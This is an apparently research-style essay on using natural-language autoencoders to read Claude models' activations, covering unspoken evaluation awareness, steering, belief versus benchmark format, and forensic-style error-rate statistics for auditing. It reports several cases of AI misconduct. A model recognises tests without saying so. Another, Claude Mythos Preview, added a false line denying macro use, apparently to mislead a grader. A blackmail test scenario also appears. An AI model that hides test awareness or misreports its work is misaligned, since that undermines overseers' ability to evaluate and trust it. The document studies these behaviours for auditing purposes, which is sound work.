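For each transcript, the researchers took the NLA's explanations of 50 random tokens from the model's responses. Another model graded whether each explanation referred to a test, and one such reference was enough to flag the transcript. The grader had to ignore explanations that merely described the task. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness of a test, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97 per cent of the time. This agreement shows that the grader classifies explanations much as people do, but it doesn't show that the explanations are true.

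The evaluations were seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. For comparison, the researchers used internal transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Code programming tool and conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. They also included real conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards, because these cover subjects similar to those in alignment tests.

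The method flagged 2 of the 50 Claude Code transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor, although two cases are too few to estimate it precisely. The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives figures of 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified and under 1 per cent for ordinary user conversations.

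The two flagged transcripts suggest how a false alarm can arise. The NLA may have correctly detected that the conversation was about evaluations, and the grader may then have mistaken that topic for a suspicion. An evaluation whose text discusses testing could produce the same error.

The model's own words would have revealed much less, since it mentioned being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on only one evaluation, the blackmail test. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, spoken awareness of being tested had improved since Claude Opus 4.5, but the newer model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

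On the blackmail test, however, the NLA found less awareness than the model expressed in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling, since 50 tokens are a small part of a response that runs to thousands. Suppose the model voices its suspicion in 50 tokens of a 3,000-token response. Even a perfect explainer that could detect the suspicion only in those tokens would miss it with probability

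(1 − 50/3000)⁵⁰ ≈ 43 per cent

But the researchers also looked at tokens right next to the spoken suspicion, and the explanations there did not mention it either, so sampling cannot account for the omission. The blackmail test is the only one of the 16 in which the transcripts often provide something to check the explanations against, and there the NLA missed awareness that the model had put into words. This matters a great deal when an NLA's explanations are used to conclude that a model lacks such awareness.

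Random sampling may also miss some states. When Bazzani and Mossing applied NLAs to models with a secret word, the explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else. If suspicion also shows up mainly at particular tokens, auditors need to identify those tokens before they can interpret its absence elsewhere.

### Steering and more realistic prompts

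For the second test, the researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested with those on a matched prompt that did not. Adding the difference to the model's activations should make the model more inclined to think it is being tested, and subtracting it should make the model less inclined to think so. They added or subtracted the difference at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of the typical activation length. Adding it raised the NLA's measure and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six evaluations they tried, including two question-and-answer benchmarks on which the model never mentioned being tested.

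They also re-examined nine alignment evaluations from the original audit, in which Anthropic had subtracted the signal in increasing amounts. On six, the model showed almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, both the NLA's measure and spoken awareness fell steadily as more of the signal was subtracted.

Subtracting the signal about testing was more informative than adding it. The researchers added the signal directly to the layer that the NLA reads, so the NLA could report it even if it could not detect a suspicion that arose naturally. Subtracting the signal reduced reports that the NLA had made about the unaltered model. However, the signal came from a prompt that mentioned testing, so it may represent the topic as well as the belief.

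For the third test, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry question that had opened with "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" became a chatty message from someone who had just run the sample in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA's measure of awareness was equal or lower on all 11 rewritten evaluations, but several differences were within the noise, and the measure was already low on some evaluations before the rewrite.

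### A relative measure

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness, but they call their measure relative rather than calibrated. It can show that awareness is higher in one set of transcripts than in another, but not how high it is in either. A score of 20 per cent means that a fifth of the transcripts contained at least one flagged explanation, not that the model considers a test 20 per cent likely. The score would also rise if the researchers read more tokens, even if the model stayed the same.

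The researchers recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions. Comparing two versions of the same evaluation is safer than comparing different evaluations, because a brief suspicion is easier to miss in a longer response. A developer could reasonably cite the measure to argue that a rewritten test arouses less suspicion than the original, but a low score would not prove that the model mistook the test for real use.

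### Belief or benchmark format?

Šekrst and Geld accept that the three tests reveal a state that tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but object that nothing shows this state is a belief. They argue that a state encoding artificial wording or benchmark layout would respond to all three changes in the same way.

Probes for evaluation awareness have had this problem. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages. Devbunova then had another model rewrite real user messages as benchmark questions, and collected test items in conversational form. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer indicated whether a prompt was an evaluation. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

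| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real user messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so style was not the cue. The second probe did much better, but it may have learned to recognise the content's source, since all the real messages came from one collection.

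An earlier paper, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), ruled out two superficial cues but not layout in general. Its probe scored 0.816 at ranking evaluations above deployment, where guessing would score 0.5. Classifiers that used only prompt length or the number of special characters scored below 0.6.

The NLA study covers part of Devbunova's design. Its more realistic prompts put test questions into conversational form, and its flagged user conversations were real requests on the subject matter of alignment tests. Adding real requests in benchmark form would complete the design, but the result would be harder to interpret for an explainer that reports beliefs than for a probe of context. A model may well believe it is being tested when a genuine request is laid out like an exam question, and an explainer that reports this belief would be right.

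To separate belief from format, researchers need cases in which the two conflict. They could keep the exam layout but give the model good reason to think a real person needs the answer. A belief that it is being tested should then weaken, while a state that encodes only the layout should stay the same. The reason would have to be indirect, because an explainer could repeat a plain statement from the text.

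A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides 20 closed questions for this and averages the answers. Seventeen are directly about evaluation, and three are about indirect signs, such as whether the exchange seems to have emerged naturally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model may work out the answer only when it rereads the whole conversation, and that a deceptive model may lie.

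### Russian replies and the rigged tool

Researchers can test explanations of ordinary behaviour against other kinds of evidence. In the case of the Russian reply, the researchers looked in the training data and found the mismatched prompts and responses they had suspected.

This is good corroboration because the search could have found nothing and the training files do not depend on the NLA. It supports the claim that faulty data caused the language switching. It is weaker support for the claim, suggested by the NLA's output, that the model believed the user was a native Russian speaker, because the same data could have taught the model to switch languages in response to certain cues without forming any belief about the user. Retraining the model on repaired data would directly test the first claim but not the second.

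The rigged-tool case shows that evidence can corroborate one part of an explanation and leave another untested. The model had been told that users could not see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately. The NLA's explanations described the model as relying on an answer it had worked out earlier, and they also referred to deception. The researchers checked the explanations with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from when the model read the question. When the model wrote its answer, this feature outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output. This supports the claim that the model relied on an earlier answer, but it does not test the references to deception.

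The graph supports only the claim about the earlier answer, and an auditor should not treat the claim about deception as more credible because the other proved right. The graph is also only an estimate. Šekrst and Geld regard such graphs as hypotheses until someone alters the features and the output changes as expected. Here, an auditor would suppress the feature for 91 and check whether the model then reports 492.

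Anthropic advises treating explanations as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best for ordinary behaviour, where it is least needed. Training data and attribution graphs can confirm explanations of such behaviour, but there is often no comparable check for hidden objectives or strategic deception in a production model.

### Editing an explanation

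Causal editing, the method that changed the couplet's rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", comes closer to testing such claims. Researchers add Δ, the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the edited and the original explanation, to the target model's activation h:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the intervention. If the original statement describes something the model uses, the model's behaviour should change to match the edited statement. The verbalizer and reconstructor were trained together, so they could share errors, but the test measures the target model's behaviour, which neither of them controls.

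In the couplet, the edit worked about half the time. Eliminating "rabbit" from the model's rhymes took an α of at least 0.5, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Claude Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, for which they used an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. An edit may therefore fail because the researchers chose the wrong layer, even if the explanation is true.

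Another possible explanation for the successful edits is that the vector simply made the model more likely to say "mouse", because the new text contained that word. The experiment with odd and even numbers avoids this problem.

A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, led to that experiment. During training, the model had instructions not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer code). It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. The NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then studied similar reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6, using the prompt that rewarded even numbers.

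The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation of a single token, the bracket closing the description of the reward. The model then gave odd numbers, as the user had asked, more often than after a push in a random direction, and it always answered with a number. Dubach considers this the strongest causal evidence in the study because the edit did not supply the answer.

The result is still fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. A random push is also a fairly weak control. A better one would be an edit of similar size that keeps the meaning, such as changing "reward" to "bonus", which should not change the answer. Passing that test would still not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection that the edited state need not be a belief.

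Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors routinely make such edits. If changing a statement hardly affects the reconstruction, auditors should mark the statement as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, they should steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the statement predicts. Šekrst and Geld would also report statements about what a state does separately from those that only help to identify it, so that readers can see which have passed.

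This check works only with a behaviour that depends on the belief. An auditor could change "this feels like a constructed scenario" to "this feels like a real situation", but if the model refuses to blackmail Kyle in either case, the auditor learns nothing about what it believed. The auditor would need another behaviour that differs between tests and real use.

### When agreement adds weight

Agreement between two methods is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Take two tools that each flag 80 per cent of the runs in which a model suspects a test and 5 per cent of the runs in which it does not. If their errors are independent, both flag a run 64 per cent of the time when the suspicion is present and 0.25 per cent of the time when it is absent. The likelihood ratio is

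0.64 / 0.0025 = 256

compared with 16 for one tool alone. Now suppose that both tools react to benchmark layout and therefore share four-fifths of their false alarms. Both then flag 4 per cent of the runs without suspicion. Since they can flag at most 80 per cent of the others together, the ratio cannot exceed

0.80 / 0.04 = 20

and the second tool has added almost nothing.

Methods for reading activations can share mistakes in many ways. An NLA begins as a copy of its target, so the two share background assumptions, and Denamganaï acknowledges being unable to separate the explainer's assumptions from the target's. In the evaluation-awareness study, Claude models also wrote both the summaries for the NLA's initial training and the more realistic prompts, and a Claude model judged whether those prompts were more realistic. If Claude models share an idea of what a test looks like, the steps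 of the study could support one another even if all of them were wrong about the target's belief.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA explanations and the features of sparse autoencoders. But both tools learn to reconstruct the target model's activations, and the features tend to be much broader than the NLA's claims. A feature for "testing" would fit both an explanation that the model suspects it is being tested and one that the text is about tests. The training files in the Russian case are better corroboration because they do not come from reading activations.

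Two explainers that read different layers can disagree even when both are accurate, because something easy to detect at one layer may be hard to detect at another. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, then gave it activations from other layers. For six models with secret words, it revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. When they added a concept at layer 12, the NLA detected it more reliably at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24.

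### How little two readers have in common

Denamganaï measured how much different methods agree when applied to the same conversation. A language model split each method's output into short concepts and judged whether the other method's output supported them. Denamganaï then repeated the comparison with outputs from different conversations, to see how much agreement would occur even without a shared conversation.

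For Gemma-3-12B, an activation oracle and an NLA that read the same activation agreed only slightly more than this baseline. The NLA's explanation did not support 71 per cent of the oracle's concepts, and the oracle's answer did not support 84 per cent of the NLA's. The oracle's answers at two different layers overlapped about as little with each other as with the NLA's explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the NLA had almost nothing in common with the logit lens, an older method that treats an activation as if it came from the model's last layer and lists the most likely next tokens.

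These figures do not show that most of the concepts were false. A concept counted as unsupported even if the other method merely didn't mention it, and the oracle gave only about 4 concepts per activation, compared with the NLA's 12. If each of the oracle's concepts could support only one of the NLA's, about two-thirds of the NLA's would remain unsupported even with perfect agreement. In the conversations Denamganaï inspected, the oracle tended to describe the content, while the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply, so both descriptions could be correct.

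Auditors would learn more by using both methods to answer the same narrow question and deciding in advance what counts as a yes. If one method then indicates that the model suspects a test and the other indicates that it does not, at least one of them is wrong. If the output of one method never mentions tests, the two methods do not disagree.

Agreement between methods also needs careful interpretation, especially when none of them finds anything. In Denamganaï's experiment on hints, the NLA, the activation oracle and the logit lens all gave readers little help in telling whether a hint had caused the answer. One reader was even slightly less accurate with the oracle's answers than with text from another prompt. Yet a simple probe found relevant information in the same activations. In a small set of explanations from the end of the hint itself, the NLA did describe the hint, but it did so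 whether or not the hint had changed the answer. Because the three methods shared a blind spot, an auditor would have been wrong to treat their failure to find anything as independent confirmation.

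## How should an explainer's error rate be measured and used?

To find blind spots like this one, researchers have to run an explainer on many cases with known answers and count its mistakes. Forensic scientists already test human examiners this way, and their disputes about how to count mistakes apply almost directly to explainers.

### The two error rates of fingerprint examiners

After the FBI misidentified Brandon Mayfield, one of its review committees recommended testing the accuracy of fingerprint examiners. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. To make the pairs from different people difficult, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people for similar prints, the same kind of search that had produced Mayfield's name.

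The examiners declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5 per cent of comparisons of prints from the same person, so they were about 50 times as likely to miss a true match as to declare a false one. Quoting only the lower figure would be misleading in a case that depended on an exclusion. Quoting only an explainer's low false-alarm rate would be misleading in the same way when a safety case needs to show that something is absent.

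Misses are also easy to overlook. In the test, 85 per cent of examiners wrongly ruled out at least one match, yet 65 per cent of participants said they knew of no such error in their own work since training. Auditors are in a similar position, because they discover a false alarm when they follow it up and find nothing, but may never learn of a fault that the explainer failed to report.

The false matches involved five crime-scene prints, four of which came from galvanised metal treated with a light grey powder that often made the ridges appear light instead of dark. Only 18 per cent of the crime-scene prints in the non-matching pairs came from that surface, so an examiner with such a print should not rely on the figure of 0.1 per cent.

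Errors can cluster in individual people too. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a newer study of 156 examiners, with 0.2 per cent false matches and 4.2 per cent false exclusions. One participant made most of the false matches, so the average doesn't describe that person or the others. A trained explainer is comparable to an individual examiner, because two NLAs trained with the same recipe can differ. A safety case should therefore cite the error rate of the NLA the auditors used.

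### Vague answers

Examiners may also answer "inconclusive", and how researchers count these answers can greatly change an error rate. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) asked 173 examiners whether bullets had come from the same gun. For bullets from different guns, the examiners gave 20 false identifications, 1,861 inconclusive answers and 961 correct eliminations.

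| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 20 / 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Leave them out | 20 / 981 | 2.0% |
| Count each as half an error | 950.5 / 2,842 | 33.4% |
| Count them as errors | 1,881 / 2,842 | 66.2% |

Monson and colleagues reported the first figure. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, compare all four treatments and note that American guidance on medical tests in effect uses the first and last as lower and upper bounds. Bounds of 0.7 and 66 per cent reflect the uncertainty fairly, but they are too far apart to help a jury much.

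Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, argue that no choice among these rates is satisfactory. A method that always answers "inconclusive" has an error rate of zero and is useless. They recommend publishing how often each answer occurs for each true state:

| True state | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
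| Same gun | 76.6% | 20.5% | 2.9% |
| Different guns | 0.7% | 65.5% | 33.8% |

The error rates leave out some of the information in the full table. In this study, an inconclusive answer was about three times as likely when the bullets came from different guns as when they came from the same gun, so it was weak evidence that they did not match. Luby and Kadane cite a finding that prosecutors may use inconclusive results as evidence of guilt, which would be backwards on these figures.

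A vague explanation is an inconclusive answer. If a model suspects it is being tested and the explainer writes only that the model is "reasoning carefully about the scenario", the explainer has neither reported the suspicion nor missed it outright. An explainer can avoid false alarms by never writing anything specific, and the NLA that received a factuality reward throughout its training did become less specific.

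Suppose researchers test an explainer on 100 transcripts that contain a fault. It reports the fault in 40, gives an answer too vague to interpret in 45, and gives a specific account that omits the fault in 15. The miss rate is 15 per cent if they count vague answers as correct, 27 per cent if they exclude them, and 60 per cent if they count them as misses. When the explainer is used to show that a fault is absent, 60 per cent is the right figure, because an auditor would have seen no warning in 60 of the 100 transcripts.

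Hedged answers cause a related problem. In a study of handwriting comparison, examiners could say that one person had "probably" written two samples. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) objected that the researchers had counted a wrong answer as an error only if it was definite. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) responded that examiners use the levels of the scale to convey different strengths of evidence. Both points apply to an explanation that includes "possibly a test scenario". Researchers can reasonably treat it as a weaker report, but they have to use the same rule for faulty and sound models, and auditors have to apply that rule in the real audit. Otherwise a hedged statement could count as a detection in the validation study but be ignored in a release review.

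Researchers can also investigate where the vagueness comes from. Luby and Kadane compare how much inconclusive answers vary between examiners with how much they vary between the items:

r = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

The value of r is 0 if every examiner finds the same few items inconclusive, which makes the items responsible, and 1 if a few examiners find everything inconclusive. Their statistical model gave an r of 0.20 for fingerprints from different people. For bullets from different guns, it gave 0.87 among examiners who sometimes ruled out a match on fine marks. By this estimate, those examiners' own tendencies kept them from reaching the right answer about half the time, although their reported error rate was 0.8 per cent.

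Researchers could train several copies of an explainer and run them on the same activations. If only some copies are vague about an activation, the fault lies in the explainers. If all of them are vague, the activation may lack the information, and another layer may be worth trying. But the copies could also share a weakness from their training, as suggested by the probes that detected hints in Denamganaï's experiment.

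### Missing participants and missing answers

Most participants in forensic studies are volunteers. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, examined the entry conditions for the bullet study, which included working for a public laboratory and belonging to a professional association. They found the curricula vitae of 60 firearms experts who had testified, and only 38 per cent met both conditions. These experts were not a random sample either, but the comparison suggests the study left out many people whose testimony juries hear.

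Participants also skip questions. In most of the studies that Khan and Carriquiry could check, about a third of enrolled participants answered nothing. They estimate that active participants in the bullet study left about 35 per cent of their comparisons unanswered across all its stages. If people tend to skip the comparisons they would have got wrong, the published error rate is too low.

To show how large the effect could be, Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study in which 18 per cent of answers were missing and examiners skipped 87 per cent of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The false-positive rate was 0.7 per cent among the visible answers, the same as in the real study, but 3.6 per cent with the missing answers included. The real data do not fit this scenario well, because everyone who made a false identification had answered all of their questions. The simulation shows only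 that a published summary could look the same whether or not examiners skip the comparisons they would get wrong. Khan and Carriquiry also found, in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (2023), that a reported rate of 0.4 per cent could be at least 8.4 per cent after adjusting for missing answers.

Like volunteers in a study, model organisms may not be representative, because researchers test explainers on hidden traits they know how to plant and can confirm. The CHIVE test of causal claims excluded every edit that changed a behaviour's frequency by between 15 and 50 percentage points. This kept the correct answers clear, but the scores do not cover moderate effects.

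A validation study should list every case the researchers assigned, including those where the explainer produced garbled text, the grader failed or the researchers dropped the model organism. Suppose an explainer misses 5 of 80 completed cases and the researchers dropped another 20. The miss rate among completed cases is 6 per cent, but the rate across all 100 would be 25 per cent if the explainer had missed every dropped case too.

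### What counts as one error?

An explainer's error rate means little unless researchers say what they counted. Fingerprint examiners give one answer for each pair of prints, but an explainer can write thousands of sentences in a single audit.

| Unit | What the false-alarm rate measures |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often a single statement about the fault is false |
| Explanation | How often the text for one activation wrongly reports the fault |
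| Transcript | How often a sound conversation triggers the auditors' rule for flagging it |
| Audit | How often the examination of a sound model ends in an alarm |

Small rates grow quickly from one level to the next. Suppose that the explanation of a single token has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and that auditors flag a transcript if any of 50 explanations does so. If the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate per transcript is

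1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

Suppose the audit covers 200 transcripts, each with a 4 per cent chance of a false flag. Auditors should expect 8 false flags from a sound model. The chance of at least one is over 99.9 per cent, so treating any flagged transcript as a finding would produce a finding against almost every sound model. If the auditors required at least 14 flagged transcripts, the false-alarm rate per audit would be about 3 per cent.

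Stricter rules also miss more real suspicions. If each explanation has a 2 per cent chance of revealing a real suspicion, requiring one mention in 50 explanations detects it 64 per cent of the time. Requiring two mentions would reduce the false-alarm rate from 4.9 to 0.1 per cent, but detection would fall to 26 per cent. A developer must therefore take both rates from the same rule.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely for explanations of the same conversation. If all 50 explanations were always wrong together, the rate per transcript would stay at 0.1 per cent. Fingerprint examiners' errors were not independent either. Ulery and colleagues estimated from the data that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair of prints 0.85 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent if false exclusions were independent. It is safest to measure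 errors directly at the level where someone will make a decision.

An audit also includes a grader that reads the explanations and perhaps a person who interprets the grades. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, gives a formula for the total error of such a chain in corporate information systems. If an explainer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a grader 3 per cent and a reader 5 per cent, and any one mistake spoils the result, the total is

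1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17 per cent

Perrier warns that this too assumes independent errors and recommends measuring the joint error when the errors are dependent. For an explainer, that means testing the whole procedure, including the grader and the flagging rule.

Even at the right level, a single overall rate can obscure high rates in the cases that matter. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found were both about designing evaluations. The false-alarm rate may be close to zero for ordinary programming and much higher for conversations about testing, just as fingerprint errors were concentrated on one kind of metal. A study should report a separate rate for each kind of transcript the safety case covers.

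### What a small sample can show

Those two transcripts were 4 per cent of the 50. Chance could have affected this figure, so statisticians calculate a range of true rates under which the result would not be surprising. A common choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the rate at which 2 or fewer flags would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which 2 or more would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. For 2 in 50, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 per cent.

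The 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified is well above the whole interval, but a score slightly above 5 per cent, the cut-off that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, is not. Suppose 5 of 50 transcripts from an evaluation were flagged, compared with the 2 in 50. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still arise about 44 per cent of the time.

A study with no errors has the same limitation. If an explainer makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

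1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Sixty trials without an error show only that an explainer's error rate is probably below about 5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 error-free trials, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

Trials that resemble each other provide less evidence about an error rate than the same number of independent trials. In the bullet study, ten examiners made all 20 false identifications, so Monson and colleagues used a method that allows each examiner a different error rate. Their interval was 0.3 to 1.4 per cent, wider than the 0.4 to 1.1 per cent given by the simpler method.

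The difference could be far greater for explainers. Suppose an explainer finds the hidden trait in all 1,000 transcripts, but the transcripts come from only five model organisms. If it generally detects a trait in either all of an organism's transcripts or none of them, the study amounts to five trials, and the miss rate for a new trait could be as high as 45 per cent. Researchers who want a tighter limit need more organisms, because further transcripts from the same five would hardly help.

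### From an error rate to a conclusion

An error rate measures how often an explainer is wrong in cases where the truth is already known. Reviewers need to know how likely a fault is given the explainer's report, which also depends on the fault's base rate, or how common it is.

Take an audit procedure that detects a fault in 90 per cent of faulty models and raises a false alarm for 4 per cent of sound ones. Suppose that 1 per cent of models have the fault. Of 1,000 models, 10 are faulty, and the procedure flags 9 of them. It also flags about 40 of the 990 sound models. The share of alarms that are right is

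9 / (9 + 39.6) ≈ 19 per cent

or fewer than one in five. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate makes this figure very unstable. If the 4 per cent came from 2 errors in 50 audits, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per cent, and the share of correct alarms anywhere from about 65 to 6 per cent.

Clean reports depend on the detection rate instead. Suppose that reviewers start with a 10 per cent chance that a model is faulty. If the procedure detects 90 per cent of faults, the chance after a clean report is

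(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.96) ≈ 1.1 per cent

If it detects 30 per cent, the chance falls only to 7.5 per cent, and the reviewers know little more than before. The table gives the results for other starting points, all with a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent.

| Chance of a fault before the audit | Chance after an alarm (90% detection) | Chance after a clean report (90% detection) | Chance after a clean report (30% detection) |
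|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 71% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 96% | 9.4% | 42% |

The last row matters because researchers often test explainers on sets in which half of the cases have the fault. In such a test, 96 per cent of alarms could be right, but that figure would not apply where faults are rare. The fingerprint study also used a high proportion of true matches. It found that 99.8 per cent of declared matches were correct, but 59 per cent of the comparisons behind that figure involved prints from the same person. If only 1 per cent had, the same error rates would have made about 80 per cent of declared matches correct. Ulery and colleagues point out that true matches are much rarer when a computer search supplies the candidates than when detectives already have a suspect.

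The National Research Council worked through a similar case in its 2003 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It imagined screening 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom were spies, with a lie detector that was quite accurate by the standards of the field. If the examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 innocent employees would also fail the test. If they set it to protect innocent employees, only 39 of them would fail, but 8 of the spies would pass.

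Passing the test would also be weaker evidence of innocence than it seemed. At the first threshold, 99.98 per cent of the employees who passed would be innocent, but so were 99.9 per cent of all the employees. A developer could mislead in the same way by pointing out that hardly any of the models an explainer cleared later misbehaved, if few models misbehave anyway.

The polygraph comparison has limits. An innocent employee who fails a polygraph may lose their career, whereas a false alarm about a model mainly takes up auditors' time, if they can check it. The National Research Council also chose the number of spies for its example, but nobody knows what share of frontier models have hidden goals. A safety case can still show how its conclusion changes over a range of starting assumptions, as in the table. If the argument works only when the fault was already very unlikely, the explainer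 adds little, and the developer needs to justify the starting assumption by other means.

### Applying the rate to a new model

All of these calculations assume that the rates apply to the model under review, which is the hardest part to justify. Researchers can measure a detection rate only on models with known faults, which in practice means model organisms. They then have to argue that the new model resembles those organisms in the ways that affect detection. Testing more model organisms would make the measured rate more precise, but it would not show that the rate applies to the new model.

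For forensic evidence, Swofford and colleagues ask whether the analyst followed the procedure that researchers tested (conformance) and whether the researchers collected their performance figures under conditions relevant to the case. Conformance matters because figures for one procedure don't measure the performance of another, even a better one. Auditors who read a different layer, sample fewer tokens or change the grader's instructions no longer have a measured error rate.

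Developers can address conformance by writing the procedure down and following it. Relevance needs evidence, and the most direct of several kinds comes from model organisms built from the frontier model itself. Researchers would plant traits in copies of the model and run the same explainer on the same layer, so differences in size and architecture could not change the error rate. The rate could still differ between planted traits and those that arose by accident.

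To narrow that gap, researchers can vary how they plant the trait, for example by using fewer training examples, mixing in more ordinary data, or rewarding the behaviour indirectly instead of demonstrating it. If detection stays near 90 per cent as the traits become fainter and the training more natural, it would more plausibly hold for an accidental fault. If it falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the developer should expect it to be lower still for an accidental fault. Another good test is to predict the detection rate for a new type of organism from the rates for the others before running the explainer on it. The audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a single organism, so it cannot provide this kind of evidence.

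Real faults that people discover by other means are scarcer but more relevant. When users or engineers find one, auditors can check whether the explainer had reported it before the discovery. A developer that recorded the results could, over time, estimate the explainer's miss rate for real faults, although only for those that somebody eventually noticed.

Developers can also run the explainer on the new model and check its statements about the text against the transcript. If these statements are much less accurate than they were on the model organisms, the explainer probably does not work well on the new model, and developers should not use the old detection rate. High accuracy would be weaker evidence that the explainer does work well, because an explainer can identify topics accurately and still miss goals.

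Reviewers who remain unsure can include their doubt in the calculation. Suppose that they think there is a 60 per cent chance that detection on the new model is 90 per cent, as measured, and a 40 per cent chance that it is only 30 per cent. The average is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 66 per cent

and a clean report then lowers a 10 per cent chance of a fault to 3.8 per cent, instead of 1.1.

An explainer's error rate can also stop applying. Further training of the target model can change its activations, so each new version needs a fresh check. Retraining the explainer in effect produces a new explainer, so the old rate no longer applies. The rate also stops applying if the developer uses the explainer's reports to guide training, or if auditors start using the explainer on a kind of transcript that the study did not include.

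A developer could check whether the old rate still holds without repeating the whole study. It could keep 50 varied test cases with planted faults, recreate them in each new version of the model, and withdraw the rate if the explainer missed 10 or more. Assuming the cases are independent, the developer would wrongly withdraw the rate about 2.5 per cent of the time if the explainer still detected 90 per cent of faults. If detection had fallen to 70 per cent, the developer would correctly withdraw the rate 96 per cent of the time.

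Ideally, auditors should not know which cases are planted. Ulery and colleagues considered hiding test prints in examiners' ordinary work, but thought this might be infeasible for laboratories that handle physical evidence. They thought it might be possible where casework is fully electronic, and audits of language models always are.

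## What should adversarial testing of an explainer cover?

An explainer can have a good average detection rate and still miss the faults that matter most. Suppose that it detects 90 per cent of common faults but only 10 per cent of a rarer kind, which makes up a twentieth of the test cases. The average is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86 per cent

If the model under review has a fault of the rarer kind, a rate of 10 per cent applies. Adversarial testers search for such groups.

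Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, propose a formal version for programs whose output prosecutors use as evidence. They imagine a program that is right about 99 per cent of DNA mixtures and always wrong about the rest. Its high average is no help to a defendant whose sample belongs to the remaining 1 per cent. In their scheme, the defence chooses a family F of test distributions that resemble the case, and a check, such as a maximum error rate. A program A passes only if

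check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

One group might contain mixtures with the same number of contributors as the sample in the case, and another might contain mixtures with a similarly small amount of DNA. The program has to pass on the group where it performs worst, and a group with too few samples for a confident estimate counts as a failure.

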